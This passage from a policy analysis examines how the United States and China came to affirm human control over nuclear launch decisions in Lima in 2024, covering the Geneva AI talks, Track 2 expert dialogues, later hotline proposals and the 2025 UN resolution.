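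But China also declined two texts that had no nuclear sentence, the final Political Declaration and the A Coruña document, so it must have had other reasons for declining those. The United States wrote the declaration, and China had little reason to endorse a rival's rules for military AI. Both texts, like the Seoul blueprint, also cover testing, legal reviews and information sharing at length, and a government can only endorse such a document as a whole.

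Status could also have played a part. In Seoul, China would have been one of about sixty signatories to a text whose nuclear sentence the United States, Britain and France had written and whose other principles resembled an American declaration. An agreement with the American president alone put China on an equal footing with the United States. China's signature on the Call to Action in The Hague, where the Netherlands and South Korea were also the hosts, weakens this argument. China was evidently willing to join a large group under those sponsors when the text was vaguer and had no nuclear clause.

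China may also have withheld the promise in Seoul so that it could bargain with it later. Vaddi says the United States had tried for a couple of years to get a matching statement from China, so Beijing knew that Washington wanted one. Making the promise at a conference that could offer nothing in return would have left Chinese diplomats with less to offer at a meeting between the two presidents. No document confirms this motive, but it would explain the timing without assuming that anyone in Beijing changed their mind about AI in those two months.

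Fear of an accident explains the sequence least well, because the danger was the same in September as in November. The wording probably mattered most in Seoul, since China had accepted a text from the same organisers a year and a half earlier, but the blueprint was also more detailed in other respects. Standing and bargaining better explain why China was then willing to make a similar promise to Washington.

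## The United States and China, November 2023 to November 2024

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Neither government has released a draft of the sentence, and nearly everyone who has publicly described the bargaining is American. China's reasons can therefore only be inferred from its official texts, its specialists and the order of events.

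### From Woodside to Lima

Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, raised the idea of human control over nuclear weapons in a June 2023 speech, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan for the Arms Control Association*. He first described the strain on existing nuclear agreements, including Vladimir Putin's suspension of New START, and proposed that the five nuclear-weapon states notify one another of missile launches. Breaking Defense quoted him as saying that this could lead to further steps, such as crisis channels among the five capitals and a human in the loop for "command control and deployment" of nuclear weapons. Britain and France had already promised human control, so in practice he was asking Russia and China. In November 2024 the United States got a narrower promise than he had proposed, and only from China.

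Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 in Woodside, California. Some press reports had predicted a pledge on AI in nuclear command. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) quotes Tong Zhao, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, who thought the two sides "may not be there yet" on a formal AI agreement. The presidents agreed only that their governments should hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* quotes a New York Times report that they set up no formal discussions on AI in nuclear command. Biden's aides said that Sullivan would keep talking with Wang Yi, China's top diplomat.

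Lawfare points out that the two governments had hardly ever discussed military AI directly, so even a non-binding statement was ambitious. The United States had also already made the promise on its own in 2022, so it could not trade its promise for China's. It had to offer something else or persuade Beijing that the promise was worth making without a concession in return.

The United States and China had three channels for talks. Their arms control officials had met in Washington on 6 November 2023, for the first such talks in nearly five years. The two sides had agreed at Woodside to send delegations to discuss AI, and these were due to meet in Geneva. Sullivan and Wang also met every few months, often in a third country.

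The arms control channel was the first to fail. According to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, based on Reuters reporting, a top American official publicly expressed frustration at China's lack of response. On 17 July 2024 China's foreign ministry suspended the talks, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan. A State Department spokesman replied that China was following Russia in refusing to discuss arms control while relations were bad.

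Sullivan visited Beijing from 27 to 29 August. He met Wang, Xi and General Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's nuclear forces. The two sides discussed a second round of AI talks but held none before Biden left office. In September China declined to endorse the Seoul text. Later that month, however, it gave Washington some notice before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. The notice was close to what Sullivan had asked for in 2023.

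Progress continued after China suspended the nuclear talks in July, so it does not seem to have depended on formal forums. Continued meetings between two officials who each had direct access to a leader seem to have been enough. It probably also helped that both governments treated the sentence as a matter of AI and put it in the AI paragraph of their readouts, so China could accept it without resuming the nuclear talks.

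### What happened in Geneva

The delegations on AI met on 14 May 2024. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a Los Angeles Times article, draws on interviews with four people who were there. They said the large American delegation arrived with high hopes but soon lost them. The Chinese side treated runaway AI, meaning systems that escape human control, as an academic concern, and quickly turned the discussion to American export controls on advanced chips. Washington had tightened those controls the month before the Woodside summit.

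Both governments' statements at the time broadly support this account. In its statement, China complained about American restrictions on its AI industry. But the United States also complained about Chinese misuse of AI, which the four participants' account leaves out. The article does not say which delegation the four belonged to. The one participant it names, Daniel Remler, led AI policy at Biden's State Department.

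American officials disagree about whether the Chinese delegates meant what they said. Sullivan thinks they did. He told the newspaper that they were less "AGI-pilled" than Americans, meaning less convinced that someone would soon build artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any intellectual task a person can. In his view, they therefore saw loss of control as rather abstract and not very relevant to how China was using AI. Scott Kennedy, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, similarly describes a Chinese strategy of spreading AI through manufacturing and the rest of the economy. Remler is more sceptical. He notes that Chinese technologists follow American work closely, and doubts that Beijing is uninterested in general intelligence or unaware of its risks.

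If Sullivan is right, China's behaviour in Geneva and Lima is consistent. Someone who finds runaway AI abstract can still see the danger of letting a computer launch missiles, because that danger depends on a government's decision rather than a forecast about future technology. Remler's view is compatible with this, but it makes the discussion in Geneva look more like a bargaining tactic.

The negotiators in Geneva probably did not discuss the nuclear sentence, since Asia Financial reports that people did not believe the talks had touched on nuclear decision-making. This suggests that Sullivan and Wang were the main negotiators of the sentence, though neither has said where the wording came from. American officials were pressing the matter elsewhere. On 2 May, less than two weeks before the Geneva talks, Paul Dean of the State Department publicly invited China and Russia to match the promise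 that the United States, Britain and France had made.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the dialogue's results "modest" and the Lima sentence its most significant advance. Sullivan concedes that Geneva produced nothing significant but says the two sides identified some areas of risk that needed more work. Singer (2026), who co-directs the Carnegie Endowment's programme on AI in China, considers 2026 a much better time for such a conversation than 2024.

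### Three versions of the Lima meeting

The United States published one readout, the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), and China published two. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) is timestamped 08:28 on 17 November. A spokesperson's summary, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), followed at 12:04. The table compares their official English texts.

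| Point on AI | White House | First Chinese text | Second Chinese text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | "affirmed the need" | "stressed the need" | "affirmed the need" |
| Risks of AI systems and AI safety | Included | Left out | Included |
| Military AI | Develop it in a "prudent and responsible manner" | Left out | Adopt a "prudent and responsible attitude" |
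| International cooperation and "AI for good" | Included | Included | Included |
| Support for each other's UN resolutions on AI | Included | Included | Included |

All three texts contain the nuclear sentence in almost the same words, which is good evidence that both governments meant to say it. China's first text omitted the points on AI risk and military AI, but the second included them less than four hours later. The omission may have been an editor's choice rather than a sign of reluctance, because China had little reason to hide its own language. The phrase about being prudent and responsible had already appeared in the position paper on military AI that China submitted to the United Nations in December 2021 and in the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi announced in October 2023.

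The paragraph seems to combine phrases from earlier documents. The words about AI risks and safety closely follow the Woodside readout. The nuclear sentence narrows the American promise of 2022 to the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the line on military AI is Chinese. This is consistent with officials assembling the text from existing papers, with each side getting the other to repeat some of its preferred language. The Americans also conceded something on wording, since their own promise was broader.

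Sullivan told reporters in Lima that the readout would present the sentence on nuclear weapons "as an agreement". The readout instead says that the leaders "affirmed the need", which is weaker than an agreement to act.

### Sullivan's account

Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, gives the fullest account by anyone who took part. He thinks nothing is easy to agree with the Chinese government, though he admits that the sentence may sound like "low-hanging fruit" because few reasonable people would argue for handing nuclear weapons to AI. Beijing is inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk. Russia had also opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, and talks with Washington on AI and nuclear security would put some distance between Beijing and Moscow.

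Sullivan writes that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate, but in a PBS television interview, *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China*, he says "nearly a year". The choice of starting date matters more than this small discrepancy. Woodside and Lima were a year and a day apart. Counting from Sullivan's speech adds five months, and his colleague Pranay Vaddi's recollection of a couple of years would add more.

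In the Los Angeles Times interview, Sullivan says that Chinese officials "naturally view" any American initiative that involves limiting a capability as a "trap". The Geneva talks give his claim some support, because the Chinese delegates moved from American safety concerns to American chip controls as though the two were one policy. They may well have looked like one policy to Beijing, because the same administration was asking China to be careful with AI while trying to keep it from buying the best chips for building it.

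Russia's influence on China's position is harder to check. Putin was in Beijing two days after the Geneva meeting, and China's suspension of arms control talks resembled Russian practice. But Sullivan does not describe any Chinese official raising the subject, and in Lima China accepted the sentence despite any difference with Russia it created. Moscow's objection may have affected where China was willing to agree more than whether it would. A promise by all five nuclear-weapon states would have required China to sign in front of Russia or help isolate it, while a line in two readouts put much less pressure on Russia.

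Sullivan's remarks on the day of the Lima meeting help to show what the Americans feared. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a reporter asked how imminent the threat was. Sullivan replied that nobody was about to give AI control of nuclear weapons. He described a long-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything" in either field, and said that "you need to start somewhere".

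No accident or scare therefore drove the American side. By Sullivan's later account, China felt even less urgency. He believes Xi and Wang accepted in principle that the two countries had to cooperate on AI, but saw this as "a longer-term process". The Lima statement differs greatly in this respect from the hotline, which followed the Cuban missile crisis.

Sullivan has reasons to stress how hard the negotiation was, since he was responsible for it and by 2026 was urging the Trump administration to resume the talks. Those reasons also gave him a motive to exaggerate the threat, which makes his denial of any imminent danger more credible. He was less forthcoming about China. When a reporter asked whether Beijing had changed its position since Seoul, he said that only the Chinese could explain their decisions. He added only that the two sides now had an agreement they had lacked at Woodside,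 and left reporters "to fill in the gaps".

### What China may have wanted

Fear of miscalculation is the motive best supported by China's own texts. In its 2021 position paper, China asks countries, especially major ones, not to seek absolute military advantage through AI, and warns that military AI could worsen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. By November 2023, there was a growing Chinese literature on the subject, which the European Leadership Network's *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023) surveys. The concern continued after Lima. An April 2025 article by Zhang Gaosheng of the China Institute of International Studies, as summarised by the Jamestown Foundation, describes several ways AI in NC3 could increase the risk of nuclear escalation.

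This fear doesn't explain why China agreed when it did, because China had already been warning about miscalculation for nearly three years before Lima, including at the time of Woodside. Some Chinese specialists also think accidental nuclear war with the United States is unlikely. Wu Riqiang, a Chinese scholar of nuclear strategy, concluded in a 2022 article in *International Security* that the risk of a conventional war between the two countries accidentally becoming nuclear was "extremely low", though he did not rule it out. He expected China's nuclear forces to survive accidental damage from conventional attacks and its leaders to keep at least emergency contact with those forces.

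Wu's article also bears on party control. He describes China's NC3 as highly centralised and says it prioritises "negative control", which means preventing any launch without an order, even if that makes it less certain that an order will get through. A leader who organises his nuclear forces this way has a strong reason to refuse a machine the power to launch. Xi also had grounds to distrust his officers. In the summer of 2023 he had replaced the leadership of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles.

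I think party control is the most likely reason China had no objection to the promise itself. No Chinese official text gives this reason, but a government would not want to say that its leader's fear of disobedience shaped its nuclear policy. Distrust of officers could also lead a ruler to prefer a machine, as the American commission on AI recognised. But engineers and officers would have to build and maintain the machine, so Xi would still depend on people he might not trust, and he would find it harder to see what they had done.

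The Chinese texts contain more direct signs of concern for standing. China's second readout says that Xi met Biden "upon request", implying that Biden asked for the meeting. Both texts include Xi's demand that the two countries "treat each other as equals" and his call for them to shoulder the responsibilities of major powers. A joint statement about nuclear war met both demands, even though by the Pentagon's estimate China had about 500 operational warheads and the United States had 1,770 deployed.

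Tong Zhao's work suggests that this motive also shapes China's nuclear build-up. In a 2024 Carnegie report, he argued that Chinese leaders expect a larger arsenal to make Western governments accept China's rise, and that this belief has driven the expansion more than any precise military requirement. If so, arms control would deprive China of some of the standing it hopes to gain from its weapons, but a statement about human control would not. That helps to explain why China could agree to the Lima sentence four months after suspending the arms control talks.

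Finally, China may have wanted to end its relationship with Biden on good terms. Donald Trump had won the presidential election eleven days before the meeting, and both Chinese readouts emphasise a smooth transition. A concession could gain China little from Biden, who had two months left in office, but it might have encouraged him to avoid new quarrels in that time. It might also have shown Trump that China was willing to deal. Sullivan told reporters he had no assurance that the next administration would carry the agreement forward.

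Almost the only evidence for this last motive is the date, which also has a simpler explanation. The Lima meeting was the two presidents' first in person since Woodside and their last before Biden left office, so any announcement the two governments wanted to make at that level had to come from that meeting.

### What the sentence leaves free

The Lima statement affirms the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not cover the steps before or after that decision, though commentators often describe it as broader. The Los Angeles Times writes that the two sides agreed to keep AI out of the "command and control" of nuclear weapons, and Sandia writes that they agreed to avoid giving AI control of "nuclear weapons systems". A caption to the article by Shanahan, the retired general, extends the statement to the "execution" of a launch. On PBS, Sullivan himself described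 it as a firm commitment that the decision "would never be handed over to an AI".

Under the Lima sentence, either country can therefore use AI for early warning, advice, targeting and transmission of the order. The sentence also doesn't restrict weapons that are outside NC3 but affect it. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) covers AI-enabled non-nuclear weapons and the credibility of a second strike (a state's ability to retaliate after an attack) in separate parts of its risk assessment. For a country with a small arsenal, AI that helps an enemy find mobile missile launchers, which the Lima sentence doesn't address, could be a greater threat than an automated launch order in Washington.

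The United States had made clear before Lima that it wanted AI in these other steps. According to The Washington Times (2024), General Anthony Cotton of Strategic Command said in August 2024 that his command barred AI from authorising nuclear operations but AI could help people analyse large amounts of intelligence and surveillance data. The Lima sentence allows that combination. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, finds that the world's militaries are rapidly integrating AI into all aspects of their operations, "including potentially" NC3.

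The evidence on China is less direct. Lora Saalman, who co-wrote *Pragmatic Approaches*, reported in 2018 that Chinese researchers were applying neural networks to hypersonic glide vehicles, some of which can carry nuclear warheads. More recently, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI) that the Chinese military had sought to use AI to speed up its decisions and act faster than its adversaries. He warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments specified which decisions people must make. Because he was talking about military decisions in general, his remarks show interest in using AI for advice but not that China has installed it in its nuclear system.

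Nobody outside the two governments can say whether the Lima statement slowed any of this work. Mennesson and Harjani found a year later that both countries remained opaque about AI's role in NC3. No public evidence shows that either country gave up a programme because of the statement, which fits the explanation that they agreed to it because it required them to give up little.

The two governments could have promised more. In May 2024, the month of the Geneva talks, *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024) recommended that the nuclear-weapon states quickly agree to a moratorium on integrating high-risk AI models. Su and Chernavskikh (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, proposed going beyond a human in the loop and setting red lines for the extent and type of AI integration. Either step would have required military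 planners to change their practices or at least disclose them. Even agreeing on what human control means would be difficult. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that academics still debate what makes such control "meaningful".

China may nevertheless have given up slightly more than the United States by agreeing to the sentence. Under its no-first-use policy, China would in principle launch nuclear weapons only in retaliation. Strategists have proposed automatic retaliation for small forces like China's that have to survive a first strike, and China could have built such a system without breaking its policy. Affirming human control made that option harder to justify. Automation would have been of little use as long as China kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles. But the Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, many of them at higher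 readiness. With more weapons ready to fire on short notice, Chinese leaders might have more reason to want automation.

### Why a cheap promise took so long

Some of the delay was due to scheduling. A statement about nuclear war carries most weight when it comes from the presidents, and they did not meet in person between Woodside and Lima. But they spoke by telephone on 2 April 2024 and could have announced the statement then. A month later, Dean was still publicly asking China to make the promise, so Beijing had apparently not yet agreed.

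Chinese suspicion explains more of it, although that suspicion cannot have been about what the sentence itself required. Chinese strategists have long objected to some American safety proposals, arguing that giving a reckless driver a seat belt encourages him to speed. On this view, a hotline or a set of rules for encounters at sea makes it safer for American forces to operate near China. Human control over nuclear weapons does not make those operations safer, but Beijing could reasonably fear the next request. Once it had accepted the principle, Washington could ask how China applied it, which systems it covered and who checked the data. The answers might expose weaknesses in a force that relies partly on secrecy for protection. Sullivan's remark in Lima about building on basic principles shows that the Americans did intend to ask for more.

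China may also have withheld the promise to win concessions, as it perhaps did in Seoul. The available evidence suggests it got little in return. In Lima, Xi complained about the American policy of a "small yard, high fences", under which the United States tightly restricts a narrow set of advanced technologies. Sullivan defended the policy to reporters afterwards, and on 2 December, about two weeks later, the United States tightened its chip controls again. China did get its own wording on military AI into the American readout, and the American president came to Xi's hotel to make the statement with him, though Sullivan said the venue was chosen because the two sides usually take turns hosting.

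A fourth possibility is that China's bureaucracy was slow. Its foreign ministry conducts negotiations, but its nuclear forces answer to the Central Military Commission. A diplomat probably could not agree to a sentence about nuclear use without approval from Xi or the military. Sullivan's meeting with Zhang Youxia in August is consistent with this explanation, but nobody has reported that they discussed the sentence.

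All four probably contributed, with suspicion and bargaining mattering most. They also show a limit of the explanation that states cooperate when little is required of them. The Lima agreement required almost nothing of either side's armed forces, yet it took more than a year of diplomatic work because China saw disadvantages in dealing with Washington at all. The explanation could be broadened to include those disadvantages, but then any delay could be treated as proof of a hidden one, and the claim would be nearly impossible to disprove.

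The two governments did not set up a working group or schedule another meeting to follow up on the sentence. Sullivan says he told the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, and that they "didn't seem particularly interested in it".

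## Unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts

Seven months before the Lima meeting, a group of American and Chinese experts agreed on a sentence about nuclear weapons that was nearly the same as the one from Lima. They belonged to a Track 2 dialogue, in which experts and former officials talk without representing their governments. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have convened this dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. If such networks influence what rival states promise each other, there should be some evidence of it in this case.

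### How the dialogue works

Fu Ying and John Allen, both former officials, led the early rounds. Fu, who chaired the Tsinghua centre, had been China's vice minister of foreign affairs. Allen, then president of Brookings, was a retired Marine general who had commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan. In *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, Fu and Allen (2020) describe three one-day meetings, held in Beijing in October 2019, in Munich in February 2020 and online in October 2020. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation helped to organise the talks, which stayed confidential until December 2020.

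The first agenda covered targets that AI weapons should never attack, human oversight, limits on training data, and how both countries might help make international norms. The teams agreed that AI weapons should comply with international law, that people should oversee them, and that the talks should continue. None of these points concerned launching nuclear weapons, but Fu warned that another country might contaminate a military system's training data, causing it to give leaders wrong recommendations.

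Later the teams put more of their work in writing. At their ninth meeting, in Munich on 18 February 2024, they compared definitions of six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". Each team compiles its own glossary, rather than trying to agree on shared definitions, so that readers can see where the two differ. The definitions are not official, but each team draws on its government's publications where it can. The American glossary, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), appeared that August and has since gained ten terms.

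The experts also write papers in which one person proposes an idea and others respond. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. A crisis may start with a technical failure or with a government's use of an AI system, whether deliberate or not. The usual way to rank these causes is to multiply the probability of each by the harm it would do, but no accepted way to estimate the probabilities exists. Sisson suggests that governments could instead count the scenarios they can foresee, or begin with the technology closest to deployment. Sun Chenghao, of the Tsinghua centre, prefers combining these approaches, because a technology that looks immature may suddenly come into use.

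Less is public about how the results reach officials. One route is personal connections, such as those of Colin Kahl, who also replied to Sisson and ran the Pentagon's policy office from 2021 to 2023. Another is publication, and the timing looks deliberate. Fu and Allen published a month before Biden took office, a commentary on the dialogue came out about five weeks before the Geneva talks of May 2024, and the latest proposals appeared about two weeks before Trump and Xi met in September 2026.

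### Who wrote the sentence first

*Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, an April 2024 Brookings commentary by Kahl and Ryan Hass, contains the closest thing to a written trace. The table shows its wording beside that of the other texts.

| Date | Text | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Fu and Allen's account of the dialogue | Human oversight of AI weapons; nothing on nuclear launch |
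| 2021 | American commission on AI | Authorising nuclear use |
| July 2022 | American, British and French paper | Actions critical to informing and executing the decision |
| April 2024 | Brookings commentary | "the final decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| November 2024 | Lima readouts | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |

The experts agreed that humans must "maintain control over" the decision, and the Lima sentence also uses the verb "maintain". Both texts are narrower than the three-power paper. The experts publicly accepted this narrower form before the two governments did.

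But the narrow form was older than their agreement. The commission on AI used it in 2021, and the same year Chris McGuire proposed, inside the White House, a statement about decisions. Kahl's office was responsible for the 2022 posture review. The experts in the dialogue may therefore have got the idea from the American government rather than the other way around. The glossary shows how easily that happens, because the American team took many of its definitions from Pentagon documents and at least one from the commission's final report. If a future American text repeats the glossary, its drafters may have used the same Pentagon documents.

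The two groups also shared acquaintances. According to China-US Focus, Fu recalled that Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt had attended a 2019 round table on AI safety in Beijing. Two years later, Schmidt's commission recommended the American pledge. This is the kind of network Peter Haas described, although Fu's recollection concerns the future risks of AI in general, not nuclear weapons.

Many other people wanted the same promise. CNAS (2024), another Washington think tank, called for agreements on human control of nuclear weapons in the same month as the commentary. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* recommended a common understanding on launch decisions as something the official talks could achieve early. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp describe the Lima statement as a first step they had argued for. ChinaTalk's *How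 Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites a count of 12 unofficial AI dialogues between China and the West. With so many experts proposing such a simple statement, some were bound to propose it before the governments agreed to it.

Any assessment of the talks' influence also has to count the ideas that were not adopted, because a group that discusses enough proposals will sometimes anticipate an official one by chance. In 2020 the Chinese team proposed grading weapons on a five-level scale, from semi-automated to fully automated, and the two teams discussed zones free of AI, but neither idea appears in the Lima text.

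The dialogue's more plausible contribution was information about what Beijing would accept. The United States had adopted the principle in 2022, but in 2024 it still needed to know whether China would agree to some version of it. Outsiders were pessimistic. In July 2024, The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground on Military Use of AI* (2024) found no sign that official or Track 2 talks were bringing the two positions together. But a Chinese team from a centre chaired by a former vice minister had already accepted the principle, and it kept working with Brookings after Brookings announced this. An American official could reasonably have inferred that Beijing did not object to the wording itself, though none has said they did.

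This would fit Robert Keohane's account of institutions better than the stronger claim that experts teach governments what their interests are. It also resembles Emanuel Adler's Cold War case in one respect, because the American government had adopted the idea before the other side accepted it.

### The proposals of September 2026

The newest papers go beyond the launch decision to attacks on the systems around it. Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, published them together through Brookings as *Advancing human control of military AI*. Reuters summarised them in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, which ran in The Straits Times.

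Sisson would allow only humans to initiate an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or its strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under somebody else's control, and the victim might not be able to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered. Jiang would set explicit red lines against AI deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents.

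Sisson's rule would still allow a general to order an AI-enabled attack on Chinese NC3. Kahl had earlier suggested a stricter mutual pledge not to use AI to interfere with the other side's NC3 at all, even on a person's order. Military planners would probably find Kahl's pledge much harder to accept, since players in the war games that Schwartz and Horowitz cite evidently saw an advantage in hacking NC3. Under Sisson's rule, planners would give up less, though they still could not allow automatic attacks at machine speed.

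### An incident with two meanings of control

Jiang's hotline proposal is based on a scenario in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious network activity. The other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone has worked out what happened.

A hypothetical example, arranged in Sisson's four phases, shows where the missing definition causes harm. In the initiation phase, a Chinese defensive system mistakes American software spying on a Chinese military network for the start of sabotage. In the action phase, seconds later, the system disables the server the intrusion came from. That server also relays data from American early-warning satellites, so in the effect phase, officers in the United States lose part of their view of Chinese missile fields. In the response phase, they have minutes to decide whether China is blinding them before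 a strike.

Officers wrote the Chinese system's rules beforehand and could have switched it off, but no one had to approve each counterattack. Whether it was under human control depends on whether the definition requires that approval.

Suppose the Americans call and ask whether the system was under human control. A Chinese officer who uses the second meaning can truthfully say yes, intending to reassure them. An American who uses the first meaning will conclude that somebody in China chose to blind the satellites, and so mistake an accident for a deliberate attack. This is worse than the outcome Jiang warns of, in which two countries use the same language to justify different degrees of autonomy.

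The American glossary would not settle the matter. Its definition of meaningful human control requires that operators make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon and know enough to judge whether the use is lawful, and that designers and trainers have made control effective. The Chinese officer could argue that switching on a system with known rules was a conscious decision. It is also unclear whether software that disables a server is a weapon. Sisson's word "initiate" needs a definition too, since Beijing could say that the American intrusion started the exchange.

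A better definition of human control would have to specify what the person does and when. Sun, in his reply to Sisson, writes that in many systems the human role is "reduced to formal approval or symbolic oversight", and he wants states to be able to demonstrate that control is real. Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) similarly calls for turning the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. But checking those safeguards exposes secrets, so Kahl favours steps that need little inspection, such as exchanging documents on how each side tests its systems without sharing the code.

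A more immediate problem is that Chinese officials might not answer the hotline. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Straits Times, notes that they refused American calls after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. She expects nobody in the Chinese system to speak until the top leadership has settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer", while the Americans in the scenario above have only minutes.

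In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, Qi Haotian (2026) of Peking University proposes a design that might help. Users of the channel would establish only whether an anomaly is real, contained, spreading or faked, without trying to resolve the crisis or assign blame. They would fill in a short template with the time, the affected sector, their confidence about the source, any signs of deception and the steps taken to contain the anomaly. A junior officer could plausibly complete such a form, but only if leaders had given permission in advance, which Freeman argues the Chinese system discourages. The form would also have to record whether a person approved the action, rather than whether the system was "under human control". The 1971 duty to report false alarms failed, which is another reason for caution.

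### What the participants claim

Experts who spend years in unofficial talks have a motive to believe that the talks matter. Qi writes that such dialogues have had "tangible policy impact" but gives no example, and he adds that bureaucratic barriers still keep their findings out of military decisions. Neither government has publicly endorsed the September proposals. The United States and China announced an AI incident channel about two weeks after Jiang proposed a hotline, but officials are unlikely to have based it on such a recent paper, and Qi had suggested something similar in June.

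Most participants claim less for the talks than Qi does. Fu and Allen wrote in 2020 that the shared understandings reflected the experts' views and not necessarily those of their governments. Brookings said the teams worked discreetly partly so that the two governments could gain confidence in dealing with each other directly. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao Qian, another Tsinghua participant, defends expert exchanges as a way to reduce misunderstanding, even if they attract no headlines. Sisson hopes only that her model will help people prepare the ground for "when the time is right". These claims are believable but hard to test, because researchers can't observe the misunderstandings that the talks may have prevented.

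A second doubt is that the Chinese experts may be relaying official positions. Parts of Xiao's reply to Sisson read that way. She complains at length about American technology controls, as Xi did in Lima and the Chinese delegates did in Geneva. It is less clear whether Sun is doing so. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026) calls a complete ban on AI in NC3 unrealistic and wants both sides to consider AI's benefits too. He would extend the Lima principle to other strategic systems after experts work out the scope in Track 2 talks. He also thinks Trump's wish to be seen as a peace president creates an opportunity for agreement, although participants rarely cite a leader's image as a reason for one.

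If the Chinese experts can say only what Beijing permits, their agreement reveals more about Beijing than an independent scholar's opinion would. But that constraint also weakens the claim that experts persuaded the Chinese government of anything. The American team has a milder version of the same problem, since some of its members helped make the policy they now discuss.

### Where each government puts the subject

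A proposal needs a government office that can act on it. The Straits Times reports that the arms-control department in China's foreign ministry, which also handles nuclear weapons and missiles, is formally responsible for AI. The US government has no single equivalent office for the arms-control side of AI and divides the work among the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies.

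Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that China sent its department for North America and Oceania to lead the 2024 Geneva talks, rather than its arms-control department. The US State Department also has an arms-control bureau, whose duties include strategic stability and emerging technology. China divides responsibility for AI among at least half a dozen ministries and agencies as well as the military, and no body has clear authority to evaluate the risks of advanced models.

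The Asia Society sees a gap between expertise and authority in both countries. The American government's main centre for testing advanced AI models, for example, has no power to regulate them. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, will play a leading part in the new talks with China because they grew out of trade negotiations he runs, although his department has traditionally done little on AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* suggests one remedy, which is to pair senior officials with technical experts and have them compare assessments of specific risks instead of negotiating.

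The department a government puts in charge can also decide whether talks survive a dispute. The Lima sentence survived China's suspension of arms-control talks over Taiwan partly because both sides treated it as an AI issue. If China's arms-control department took over the AI talks, the next dispute over Taiwan could stop both. With talks under the Treasury, the risk is instead that one side will trade AI safety for concessions on tariffs or chips.

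The September proposals would be hard to assign to a single agency in either country. In the United States, Sisson's rule would bind Cyber Command, whose commander also directs the National Security Agency. A hotline would need Pentagon staff, and a shared definition would need diplomats. China's foreign ministry could negotiate all three, but it does not run the military's networks. The Central Military Commission would have to accept the rule and decide which officer may answer the hotline.

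## The United Nations vote of 2025 and the nuclear treaty conference of 2026

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded that people keep control of NC3 systems. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, but none of the five nuclear-weapon states voted for it. By then the United States, Britain, France and China had promised human control in some form. In the spring of 2026, negotiators at the NPT review conference dropped a paragraph on AI from their draft, and the conference then ended without an agreed document.

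Explaining these refusals requires a close look at what each text called for and who wrote it, because neither fear of an accident nor the light burden of the promise would predict them.

### Mexico's resolution

Mexico began consulting other governments on a draft in July 2025, according to *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (UN Transcripts, 2025), an automatic transcript of a debate in the General Assembly's disarmament committee. In September, Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that "Humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

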